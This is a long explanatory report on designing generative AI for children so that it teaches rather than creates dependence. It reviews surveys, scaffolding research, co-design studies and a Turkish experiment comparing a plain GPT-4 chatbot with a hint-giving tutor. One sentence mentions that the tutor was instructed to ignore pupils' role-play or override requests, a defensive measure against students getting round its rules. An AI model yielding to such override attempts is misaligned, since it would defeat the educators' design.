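# Designing generative AI for children: building skills without creating dependence

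## Children, generative AI and the difference between help and dependence

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or code on request. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Children use it to do homework, look things up, make pictures and stories, and pass the time, and some turn to it for advice or company. Most use general-audience chatbots built mainly for adults. Fewer use products designed for children from the start, such as Khanmigo, a tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy.

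A chatbot can explain a division sum to a ten-year-old or simply do it. Either way the child hands in finished homework, but only the explanation is likely to improve the child's division. Much of the work on children and AI, whether in companies, schools, parliaments or child-computer interaction (the research field that studies and designs technology with and for children), is about how children can learn with AI without becoming dependent on it. Dependence here means either overreliance or emotional dependence. Overreliance is using AI help in a way that keeps the child from gaining the skill or judgement the task was meant to build. Emotional dependence is relying on an AI system for comfort or company so much that it harms the child or takes the place of people.

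### Who the children are and how much they use AI

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child generally defines a child as anyone under 18, including both a four-year-old with a talking toy and a seventeen-year-old with an essay due. The abilities needed to use AI well develop at different speeds over those years.

Young children can plan if the plan is small. *Agency in Child–AI Interaction* (Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oxford and University College London, describes a video player with which 3- to 5-year-olds built a playlist, set how long they would watch and chose what to do afterwards. The children then carried out their plans, and one announced that it was time to go outside because that was the plan. They were less likely to move on by themselves when the player automatically started another video. Longer plans are harder. Homework requires children to start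 a demanding task, stay with it and finish it, an ability that is still developing in the teenage years, according to Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026).

Children also learn to judge sources late. In surveys and interviews by EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, children with more digital skill described checking a chatbot's answers against other sources, while younger and less skilled children seemed more willing to trust the answers. Children tend to assume a computer is correct when it sounds confident, according to Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*. Being good with devices does not solve this. In the EU Kids Online comparative study (2026), children rated their technical skills fairly high and their ability to evaluate online information lower.

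Most European children now use generative AI. EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries during 2025, and 72% had used it in the past month. About half of 9- and 10-year-olds had used it, compared with nearly nine in ten 15- and 16-year-olds. The overall share was 40% in Ireland and 94% in Austria, and countries differed mostly in how many younger children used it. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by a non-profit that advises families on media, put the share who ever use AI at 86% and the share who use it daily at 24%. The American figure includes the AI summaries that search engines display above their results, so some of these children never set out to use AI.

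The same survey contains an early sign of dependence. Of the children who used AI daily, 42% expected a month without it to be somewhat hard (31%) or very hard (11%), compared with 20% of all users. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann, who directs Common Sense Media's research on young people and AI, singles out the signs of dependency among the heaviest users. Of the children who used AI for homework every day, 28% also said they had trouble starting or completing homework without it.

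These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because they record what children expect or report, and no one tested how the children managed without AI. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, since children who already found it hard to concentrate on assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, against 45% of the others). Anyone would also find it hard to go a month without something useful. Judging whether a child who would miss AI has lost anything by using it requires a clearer idea of what good help does.

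### Scaffolding and fading

Psychologists were studying that question long before chatbots. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) looked at how a tutor helps young children build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. They used the word scaffolding for help that lets a learner complete a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor keeps the child interested, points out a missed feature or temporarily makes the task smaller, without building the pyramid for the child. In the early studies, some mothers rested a hand over a block so that their child would stop fussing with it and attend to the others.

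In *The Why?*, a later lecture to reading teachers, David Wood (2021) set out how a tutor decides how much help to give. He arranges help in five levels, from a general remark to a full demonstration. The levels come from the block task, but they apply easily to a division problem such as 457 ÷ 9, where the answer is 50 remainder 7. A common mistake is to write 5 remainder 7. The child sees that nine goes into 45 five times and does not go into 7, but forgets the zero.

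| Level of help | What a tutor might offer for 457 ÷ 9 | What the child still practises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General nudge | "Have a go", or after a wrong answer, "I'm not sure about that" | Everything: choosing a method, recalling the nine times table, keeping track of tens and ones, finding the mistake |
| 2. Specific hint in words | "Start with the tens. How many nines can you take out of them?" | Finding the 45 tens, recalling that five nines are 45, seeing that this 5 means 50, dealing with the 7 |
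| 3. Specific hint with a pointer | The same question, while the tutor points at the 45 in 457 | The same recall and reasoning, without the search for where to look |
| 4. A choice between two options | "Nine goes into 45 five times. Does that 5 stand for 5 or for 50?" | One decision about place value, and the subtraction 457 − 450 |
| 5. Full demonstration | "9 × 50 is 450, and 457 − 450 is 7, so the answer is 50 remainder 7" | Following the steps, if the child reads them; handwriting, if not |

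A teacher who sees "50 remainder 7" in a child's exercise book cannot tell whether the child did all of the work or none of it.

Wood's rule for moving between the levels is to help at once when the child is stuck, give more help if that fails, and give less the next time if the child succeeds. A child who needed the pointing finger for 457 ÷ 9 should get only a nudge or a verbal hint for 365 ÷ 6, which has the same trap (the answer is 60 remainder 5). Wood admits that this sounds easy but that tutors seldom do it. Often they repeat what they have just said in more detail, and the child understands less than before. Wood also concedes that many children learn well from far less careful teaching, and that this fine adjustment matters most for struggling learners.

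Scaffolding soon became closely tied to an older idea, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with guidance from an adult or a more able classmate. Two children may both fail 457 ÷ 9 on their own, yet one solves it after a hint about the tens while the other needs to watch the whole procedure. Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with help is a better guide to what to teach next than what the child can do alone. Tasks inside the zone are worth scaffolding because the child needs no help with easier tasks and can only copy the solutions to much harder ones.

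Fading is the planned withdrawal of help as a learner's skill grows. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, treats it as part of the definition of scaffolding. If the support never fades, the learner and the tool are doing the task together permanently, which Pea calls distributed intelligence. Pea reviewed four articles on software that its designers described as scaffolding for school science, and complained that none offered evidence of fading or of what pupils could do afterwards without the software. The pupils might be like Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner.

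That complaint applies more strongly to a general-audience chatbot. Unless someone sets it up differently, it will do a pupil's twentieth division sum as completely as the first.

### How much help, and when

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people often do with shopping lists, phone contacts and satnavs. Aizza (2026) reports in *Technology can change the way children think* that children of four or five already offload when they turn an object around by hand to avoid rotating it in their heads, and that by 10 to 12 they use such aids selectively, depending on the task. Having less to remember leaves room for something new. But children as young as five study less, and forget more, when they know that the information will still be available later.

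Offloading work to a tool can harm a child more than an adult, because an adult who offloads long division has usually learned it first. Hallitschke and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which pupils lean on technology for work they should do independently, from skill skipping, in which they never acquire the skill because the tool supplied the answer. They cite studies in which exam marks fell after pupils used ordinary chatbots for practice or homework. Homework outsourcing, where AI completes the assignment and the pupil skips the practice, is the everyday form of skill skipping.

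Teachers use the term "productive struggle" for effort on a problem that is hard but within reach, where the attempts themselves teach something. Plenty of struggle is not productive, so making children struggle more won't necessarily help them learn. Wood and Heather Wood built a program that taught difficult algebra, mainly to 11- to 13-year-olds, and gave help only when a pupil asked for it. Some pupils made as many as 30 wrong attempts in a row, although the program told them each time that the answer was wrong. Wood concluded that this kind of persistence in error hinders learning.

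Researchers who build tutoring software call the problem of how much help to give, and when, the assistance dilemma. *Assistance dilemma*, from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, places it at the centre of a long-running debate in education between supporters of direct instruction and drill and supporters of discovery and learning by doing. LearnLab expects neither approach to be best in every case, because the right amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the pupil already knows. A full demonstration of 457 ÷ 9 is a sensible start for a child who has never seen long division, but it removes the only part worth practising for a child who needs just one more hint. On timing, Wood found that commercial tutoring programs stepped in after a fixed interval or a fixed number of attempts, and thought that no single waiting time could be right for all learners.

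The makers of earlier tutoring software tried to solve the dilemma with a series of increasingly specific hints. Each time the pupil pressed a button, the software gave the next hint, and the last one contained the answer. Expert human tutors tend to work this way, and it works if pupils stop at the first hint that is enough. But pupils often clicked through the hints without thinking until the answer appeared. John Anderson, who pioneered such software at Carnegie Mellon University, had warned Wood that pupils might use help to avoid effort. The habit was a serious enough obstacle that researchers began to teach pupils how to seek help. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes classroom trials of that kind of support.

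Wood expected the opposite problem, that children who need help would not ask for it. Results from the algebra program supported this. Pupils who had scored high on an earlier mathematics test made fewer errors, and after an error they were more likely to ask for help, while low scorers were more likely to make another error. So pupils can overuse or underuse a help button, and the children who would gain most from good help may be the least likely to get it. A chatbot that only responds to questions does little for a child who does not know what to ask.

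An ordinary chatbot in effect gives the answer without first offering smaller hints. Teenagers use AI for schoolwork in different ways. In *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter*, a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% got answers from it in some way, including 25% who handed in an answer unchanged, and 77% used it for help without direct answers, such as checking finished work or getting ideas. Many did both. Hint-giving tutors are meant to restore the smaller hints. They are chatbots set to respond with hints and questions instead of finished answers.

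### Agency, autonomy and empowerment

Designers of technology for children often say they want to support children's agency. This is partly a response to the worry about dependence, since a child who is in charge of a tool should be less dependent on it. But people mean different things by "agency". Voysey and colleagues define it as the ability to form intentions, make informed decisions and act on them. Following a well-known theory of motivation, they define autonomy as choice that a person endorses as their own. Empowerment also includes the outcome: meaningful choices must exist, and the child must be able to use them and reach the results he or she wants.

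The review covered 25 studies of children's agency with AI, drawn from a large computing library. Sixteen of them used the terms agency, autonomy or empowerment without defining them. Most of the 25 were not designed to study agency. The samples were small, with a median of 30 children, and only one study looked for signs of agency that had been defined in advance. Claims that an AI product "gives children agency" therefore have little evidence behind them.

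One example in the review shows why the definition matters. A child copied a story that an AI had written, declared it finished, and asked why anyone should change a story they liked. That could be a deliberate choice or passivity, and an observer cannot tell which. Even if the choice was deliberate, the child did not practise writing. A pupil can exercise agency by having an AI write an essay and later have less agency in an exam, because they cannot answer any of the questions they are allowed to choose from.

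Voysey and colleagues note that children can also suffer from too many options and often benefit from scaffolding that leaves them fewer decisions, especially when they are learning. They favour a balance between decisions and support. The video player for small children is a fair model of this balance because it gave them only a few things to decide and let them see what followed from each. Co-design applies the same idea to product development by having children help decide what a technology should do, not just test it.

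### When reliance becomes overreliance

An obvious objection to this concern is that people rely on tools for nearly everything, and mostly they are right to. Pea's examples are stairs, chairs and aeroplanes, which let people do what they could not do unaided and which nobody plans to withdraw. Calculators are a closer comparison. If a child always has one at hand, there seems little reason to insist on doing 457 ÷ 9 on paper. Pea suggests that fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, may sometimes be a rather puritanical idea, and that one should weigh the risk of losing the tool against the effort of learning to manage without it. For calculators, that risk looks small now that most people carry a phone.

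The amount of work a child can hand over distinguishes a chatbot from a calculator better than accuracy does. A pupil who uses a calculator for 457 ÷ 9 still has to read the problem, decide to divide, and see that an answer near 5 cannot be right. A chatbot can do the whole problem, from reading it to writing up the answer. Accuracy, the difference people usually cite, no longer matters for this sum, which current chatbots get right. It matters more for a history essay or a question about health, where a chatbot's answer can be fluent but wrong and the reader needs some knowledge to notice. Using a chatbot well also requires reading, planning and judging an argument, so a child who skips learning these skills cannot count on the tool to make up for it. Perhaps long division will fall out of use, but children should probably still be able to estimate that 457 ÷ 9 is about 50.

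Some disabled children need support that should not be faded. A blind pupil will go on needing a screen reader, and a pupil who cannot write by hand may go on needing a speech-to-text program. Withdrawing such support in stages would teach nothing and shut the child out. In *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter*, 44% of teenagers with a formal support plan for a disability had set up or adjusted an AI tool to their own learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one, and the survey's publishers warn that blanket bans could cut off help that some pupils need. Permanent support is compatible with learning when it removes a barrier and leaves the child to practise the skill, as it usually does. A dyslexic pupil who listens to a chapter on the French Revolution still has to understand it. In a reading lesson, however, the same tool does the reading the pupil is meant to practise, so the teacher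 has to ask how far this particular child can get in reading without it, and how hard that would be on the child.

These cases suggest a test with two questions. The first is whether the child needs the skill or judgement the task was meant to build, either to manage without the tool, to check its output, or to learn what comes next. The second is whether this child could acquire it with reasonable effort. If both answers are yes, reliance becomes overreliance when AI help leaves the child less able to do the task alone than they would otherwise have become. If either answer is no, lasting reliance may be sensible.

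By this test, how often a child uses AI doesn't show whether the child depends on it. A girl who checks her finished algebra with a chatbot every evening, and would hate to lose it, may be getting steadily better at algebra, while a boy who uses one only for his four history essays a year may not be learning to write them. Children's own accounts are not enough to tell either. Two-thirds of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that it helped them understand the work, and 39% said they felt they were missing out on learning, so some must have said both. Some children interviewed for EU Kids Online limited their use because they were afraid of losing skills. Their fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they were losing any.

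Measuring how AI affects pupils' learning requires an unassisted test, which pupils take without AI (though a pupil who needs a screen reader keeps it), and a comparison group to show how pupils using AI would have done without it. The most reliable comparison is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign the AI by lot so that keen or struggling pupils do not end up mostly in one group. To compare trials that used different tests, researchers express the gap between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about 58th in a hundred, counting from the bottom.

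## Fifth-graders judge AI helpers: a classroom study in the United States

Designers have to decide how an AI product should behave before an unassisted test can show what children learned with it, and many begin by asking children. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, did so in a pilot study with 37 fifth-graders, aged 9 and 10, from two classes at one American elementary school. The children were afraid of relying too much on AI, but the criteria they drew up for a good AI helper were mostly about other things.

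Each class had three one-hour sessions in April and May 2024, during its usual technology lessons with its usual teacher. About three-quarters of the children had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri, and two-thirds had come across AI in video games, but fewer than a quarter had used a chatbot.

### What the children wanted AI to do

In the first session the teacher showed the class how ChatGPT answers questions, makes pictures and holds a spoken conversation. The children then wrote stories and made drawings about how AI might help them in daily life. Dangol and colleagues sorted these wishes into three roles by how much of the work the AI would do.

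As an adviser, AI would help a child to plan, decide or keep going. Mira (all the names are pseudonyms) tended to procrastinate and wanted help spacing out her work when her father was busy. Sophie wanted advice on what to keep when cleaning a messy room. As a collaborator, AI would work alongside the child. Clara imagined it suggesting lyrics and a tune for a song, and Roe wanted it to read the other characters' lines while Roe learned a part in a play. In the last role, AI would do the task for the child. Ava wanted it to do homework, which would leave time for hobbies, languages and films. Ora wanted to hand over piano practice and have 30 minutes free for other things.

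Roe's and Ora's wishes differ in what the child would still practise. Roe would still have to learn all the lines if an AI read the other parts. But the only purpose of piano practice is to make Ora a better pianist, so having an AI do it would achieve nothing useful.

### What they were afraid of

Before the second session, the researchers used the stories to build six helpers, each a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose: cooking, homework, sports, games, songwriting or theatre. The children tried them in groups of five or six and filled in a worksheet about when a person's judgement would be better than the AI's.

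Ava, who had earlier wished for automatic homework, wrote that it would have no wrong answers, but "then you won't get any practice". Max expected to get most homework right but fail most tests, because the AI would not be there to help. Ora predicted that teachers would notice the gap between high homework scores and low test scores, and that the pupil might be moved down a few grades or expelled. Harper thought that a pupil who was caught might have to repeat middle school and high school. Finn predicted that failing tests would lead to having no job and then to starving to death.

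Max and Ora had more or less worked out for themselves why researchers use unassisted tests. The children were afraid of two things, losing practice and getting caught. A child who fears losing practice has a reason to ask for less help, while one who mainly fears punishment has a reason to hide the help and may also avoid good help, such as an explanation of a mistake. Dangol and colleagues were concerned that the children saw AI in schoolwork as a risky shortcut and seldom as a way to learn.

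Even those who voiced fears assumed that the AI would be right. Dangol recalls in *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, an article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, which studies children's media, that much of the talk was of AI as a magical tool that always had the right answer. The group's later work includes a game in which children catch AI making mistakes.

### What they rated

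In the third session the children wrote their own criteria, went back to the six helpers and rated each one Best, Average or Worst. Their criteria varied, but accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness came up often. They disagreed about how well the helpers did. Mira gave one helper top marks for designs she would never have thought of, while Tessa found the same output bland and without cultural references. Ava thought the AI was almost like a real person, and Yuki thought it had no emotion. Hazel complained that a six-paragraph response was hard to understand.

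One child, Jude, got stuck on 457 ÷ 9, thought it would be cheating to take only the answer, and asked for "a refresher on how to do long division". This is a sensible request, since a helper could demonstrate the method on 365 ÷ 6 and leave 457 ÷ 9 for Jude to do. Theo also wanted a step-by-step explanation before starting the homework.

Dangol and colleagues report these remarks under clarity. They found that, across the whole group, the children's criteria did not emphasise keeping control or doing things without the AI. Their explanation is that children of this age can recognise the risk of dependence but may not yet know enough about AI to judge a particular product by that risk.

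That may be right, but there is also a simpler explanation. Anyone can see within half an hour whether a helper is fast and friendly, while the effects of lost practice show up weeks later, in a test. The two sessions also prompted different thoughts, since the worksheet was about where AI falls short and the rating exercise was about which helper was best. Similarly, adults who worry about how much they use their phones still choose a new one for its camera. With Jude and Theo, at least some of the worry did affect the ratings.

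A company that built whatever children rate highest could end up with a helper that is quick, accurate, clear, imaginative and friendly, but does Ava's homework every night. A helper that gave hints instead would probably score lower on speed. Ratings like these are useful for finding out things adults might have missed, such as that long answers intimidate 9-year-olds. But a designer deciding when a helper should hold back an answer would learn more from the second session's worksheets than from the third session's scores.

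The study can't show how common these views are, because it gives themes and quotations without counting how many of the 37 children held each view, and all of the children went to the same school. Adults introduced the AI, chose which wishes to turn into helpers and collected the answers in a lesson, where children know what they are supposed to think about cheating. The helpers ran on a 2024 model, so the complaints about bland or long-winded answers may be out of date. Children of this age may also know AI better now, given how many 9- and 10-year-olds in the EU Kids Online survey were using it by 2025. Nobody tested whether the helpers affected what the children could do.

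### Co-design and the problem of children's interests

Asking children for their views is the simplest form of co-design, which can involve them much more deeply. In *The Role of Children in the Design of New Technology* (1999), the most influential account of co-design with children, the American researcher Allison Druin distinguishes four roles for them. Users work with a finished product while adults watch. Testers try out prototypes. Informants contribute when adults think their input will help. Design partners take part from beginning to end, with an equal stake in the result.

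Under this scheme, the fifth-graders were informants. Their stories determined what kinds of helper to build and their criteria determined how to rate them, but the adults built the helpers and set the timetable. The children also had only three hours in all, whereas Druin found that children and adults can need six months to get used to being partners.

In the 1970s, as trade unions gained influence in Scandinavia, researchers there started designing workplace technology with the carpenters, typographers and bank staff who would have to use it. Druin and others adapted this approach for children in the 1990s. At the University of Maryland, children aged 7 to 11 met twice a week with computer scientists, artists and educators, and together they produced storytelling robots and software. They made early models out of clay, paper and string because children can use these as well as engineers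 can.

New teams practised by redesigning everyday objects, such as milk cartons. Some groups made a spill-proof carton from plastic tubes, clay and straws. Others decided that milk cartons should be more fun and let children spill the milk in interesting ways.

The standard objection to co-design is that what children want and what is good for them can differ. The second carton is a harmless example, and an AI that does the homework is a more serious one. Druin replies that design partners negotiate, and that children "do not dictate what must happen". Nobody should expect a child to know what a curriculum has to cover or to program as well as a computer scientist. Druin also thinks that asking children what they want is not enough, especially with younger ones, who find it hard to talk about technology in the abstract, so her teams watched children as well. Observers in a Swedish school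 saw two 7-year-olds repeatedly taking the mouse from each other at a shared computer, and noted that the software might need more than one mouse, which neither child had asked for.

This reply works less well for overreliance than for milk cartons and computer mice, where an adult in the room can see the problem. Druin expects children to be able to tell designers what excites them, what bores them and what helps them learn. Designers can reasonably trust children's answers on the first two. But a child who has just had a clear, friendly explanation may feel that it helped and still be unable to do the next sum alone, and an adult watching could make the same mistake. Designers need to add an unassisted test to co-design before they can determine what helps children learn.

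### Evidence from older and larger groups

Research from 2026 suggests that the fifth-graders' fears are widespread. EU Kids Online interviewed 244 children across Europe, and almost all the Italians among them named becoming "lazy", the word Yuki had used, and losing basic skills as the main risk, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In the United States, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) presents surveys of pupils and students by the research organisation RAND. Between early and late 2025, the share of high-school pupils who thought AI could harm their critical thinking rose from 55% to 65%, Education Week (2026) reports. The share who used it for homework also rose, from 49% to 63%, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Like Jude, most of those surveyed considered it cheating to get homework answers directly from AI, but not to use it in most other ways.

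Older pupils also say they want hints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors for mathematics. When stuck, 66% would want hints so that they could keep thinking, and only 3% would want the correct answer. In an open-ended question about what a tutor should never do, 55% wrote that it should never give the answer directly. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, about half would want it to start with a small hint and add more as needed, which is close to Wood's rule for human tutors. Three-quarters would let the tutor use their working, but only 35% would let it track their attention.

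So control mattered to these pupils, at least when researchers asked about it in a questionnaire. Control also came up among 24 American pupils aged 11 to 14 who spent five mornings at a summer camp solving mathematics problems with AI "peers" and designing better ones. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students*, turned the pupils' posters into a list of 20 features and asked each pupil to choose five favourites, five dislikes, three must-haves and one deal-breaker. A must-have did not have to be a favourite; the form gave the example of a seatbelt, which is essential but not fun.

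| Feature of the AI peer | Liked | Disliked | Must-have | Deal-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects my errors and suggests I double-check | 12 | – | 9 | – |
| Gives hints, not the full answer | 5 | – | 9 | – |
| Lets me choose the type of help I get | 7 | – | – | – |
| Gives the full, correct answer right away | – | 10 | – | 5 |
| Only shows up when I ask for it | – | 12 | – | – |
| Sometimes admits "I'm not sure" | – | 10 | – | – |

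*Numbers of pupils, out of 16 usable forms in the study by Lyu and colleagues. A dash means that the feature was not among the top choices in that column.*

Only five pupils put hints among their favourites, but nine called them a must-have. Although these numbers are small, the seatbelt question may be an easy way to narrow the gap in the fifth-graders' ratings, because it lets children separate what they enjoy from what they think they need. It doesn't close the gap, since ten of the 16 disliked a helper that admits to being unsure and seven liked one that sounds like a confident expert, even though an admission of doubt often prompts a child to check. Their dislike of a helper that waits to be called is easier to defend, because Wood found that the pupils who most need help are often the least likely to ask for it.

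*Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a four-week study in which school pupils helped design a programming tutor, found the same preference for hints. One participant suggested that the tutor let users try a question several times and give a small hint on request. But these are all stated preferences, and children do not always act on them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, includes cases of children who copied generated text into their creative writing or asked for complete answers before trying a task.

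In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) compared what 98 German ninth-graders said they wanted from an AI tutor with what they typed while preparing for a mathematics exam. Beforehand, 83% wanted step-by-step examples, 70% wanted to check their understanding and only 12% chose "just give me the final solutions". In the chats, about three-quarters of a typical pupil's requests were for hints or explanations, and only 16% of all requests were to check something. Pupils who had said they wanted explanations or checks were not significantly more likely to ask for them. Only the wish for final solutions predicted behaviour. Pupils who had chosen it asked for finished work in 46% of their requests, compared with 19% for the others.

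The pupils' average score also fell, from 68% on a test before the chat to 57% on one afterwards. The drop is weak evidence about the tutor's effect, because the study had no comparison group and the second test may have been harder. The results on behaviour are provisional, since an AI model classified the messages and the human check was still under way. If they hold up, designers can't rely on pupils who sincerely want hints to ask for them, so a tutor meant to give hints will have to offer them without waiting for pupils to ask.

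## A mathematics experiment in Turkey: a chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

A designer can instruct a chatbot to give hints and withhold answers, rather than rely on pupils to ask for hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a hint-giving chatbot or no AI, and then took an exam on their own.

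The experiment ran in the autumn term of 2023, in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board. The pupils then practised on a set of problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to get the practice problems right, whether or not they worked out the answers themselves.

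The researchers assigned whole classes to one of the three kinds of practice. This comes close to assigning each pupil at random, because the school places pupils in ordinary classes at random. The researchers left honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, out of the main analysis. Pupils without AI worked with their textbook and notes. Graders from outside the school marked all the papers.

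Teachers wrote each exam problem to match a practice problem. One 11th-grade practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. To solve it, a pupil has to find the slope of the given line, which is 2/3, know that parallel lines have the same slope, and write the equation of the line with that slope through the point, which is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The exam asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4, which is y = −2x. The steps are the same, except that the pupil has to know how the slopes of perpendicular lines are related, which the second practice problem covered. Having copied the answer to the first practice problem would be little help in solving the exam problem.

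### Two sets of instructions

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same to the pupils, who could not see each chatbot's instructions. Bastani and colleagues printed the instructions for the parallel-lines problem in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, received a few sentences and the text of the problem, while the hint-giving one, GPT Tutor, received a page of rules and notes.

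| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tutor the pupil through the problem and follow the pupil's instructions | Help a pupil who is stuck on a step, and never give the full solution |
| Before helping | No condition | Ask to see the work so far and where the pupil is stuck |
| Amount of help | Whatever the pupil asks for | As little as possible at first, then more; a hint may include the next step |
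| If the pupil proposes an answer | No instruction | Confirm or reject it; if it came without guidance, ask for an explanation |
| Material from teachers | The problem | The problem, its solution in steps, common mistakes and how to respond to them |
| Usual response to a request for the answer | A full solution, often wrong | A question about the pupil's progress |

GPT Base was also meant to be a tutor, but its instructions included "Please follow the student's instructions carefully", and it usually gave an answer to pupils who asked for one. Designers should not expect much from merely telling a chatbot to act as a tutor.

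In their notes for GPT Tutor on the parallel-lines problem, teachers warned that a pupil might take the slope to be 2, the number in front of x, and supplied the correction. If a pupil suggested that the answer must look like 2x − 3y + c = 0, GPT Tutor was to confirm this and leave the pupil to find c. The designers also tried to stop pupils from getting around its rules by telling it to ignore requests to role-play or to override them.

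GPT Tutor's instructions to give a little help and then more followed Wood's rule for human tutors within a single problem, but they did not reduce help from one problem to the next. A pupil who had just solved a similar problem could get as much help as before, until the exam, when all help stopped at once. GPT Tutor also responded only when pupils opened the chat, so it could not help those who were stuck and did not ask.

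### Marks in practice and marks alone

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

| Group | Practice, with any help provided | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
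| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

*Average marks out of 100. For the two chatbots, the figure is the average without AI plus the difference that Bastani and colleagues estimated after allowing for earlier grades, teachers and similar factors.*

The percentages look large partly because the marks were low to begin with. The 17% is a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. A simpler, preregistered comparison of averages gives a loss of 3.5 marks. Either way, an afternoon's worth of chatbot use, spread over a term, lowered pupils' marks.

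GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but it did not raise exam scores. Its estimated effect was a loss of 0.4 marks, and the margin of error allows for a gain or loss of two or three. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the 36 marks that pupils gained in practice. Most of that gain disappeared when pupils no longer had the laptop. A school that looked only at practice marks would have concluded that both chatbots worked and that GPT Tutor worked especially well.

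Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker pupils during practice, but neither had a detectable effect on it in the exam.

### What the pupils typed and what they believed

Most pupils used GPT Base to get solutions. In each session, between 49% and 68% of first messages repeated the text of the problem or asked for the answer. "What is the answer?" and close variants made up 31% of first messages across the experiment. Requests for help were much rarer, and this habit did not change over the four sessions.

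Pupils sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem, and the number grew over the four sessions. By the last session, 24% of first messages proposed an answer, 22% were a stock request for help in working out the problem, and only 13% just repeated the question. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that pupils were learning to work with the tutor, which is probably partly right. But a proposed answer can also be a guess. GPT Tutor would say whether an answer was right, so pupils could try one after another, and this may be one reason why practice marks rose so much more than exam marks.

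The pupils were poor judges of how much they had learned, and a company that surveyed them would have found satisfied users in both chatbot groups. In a short questionnaire after each exam, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less than pupils without AI, although they had done worse. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not. They were also willing to give up nearly four more minutes of exam time than pupils without AI to have the chatbot beside them.

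### Wrong answers and missed practice

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong in 2023. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of cases, and in another 8% only its arithmetic was wrong. So GPT Base might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods, or by letting them skip the practice.

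Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was the lack of practice, for two reasons. First, on problems where GPT Base often reasoned wrongly, pupils lost marks in practice but did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problems. If they had learned a wrong method, they should have done worse on those too. Second, GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its wrong reasoning did. High-school pupils who read a solution ought to catch some arithmetic errors, so these pupils were probably copying without reading.

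This is good evidence of copying, but it does not rule out some harm from GPT Base's errors. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 marks, with a margin of error that includes zero. Some of the overall harm may therefore have come from mistakes that newer models would not make.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the teachers' solutions and notes. The experiment did not separate the effects of these two differences. Doing so would have required another group of pupils whose chatbot had the correct solutions and gave them on request.

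### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this kind of chatbot on adults rather than schoolchildren. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. Their chatbot used GPT-5, a much newer model, and already had the solution to every problem, which participants could get by typing "answer?"

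In the first experiment, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues then removed the chatbot without warning, and the group had three more problems to solve alone. The other group did all 15 without AI. The experiment took about 13 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

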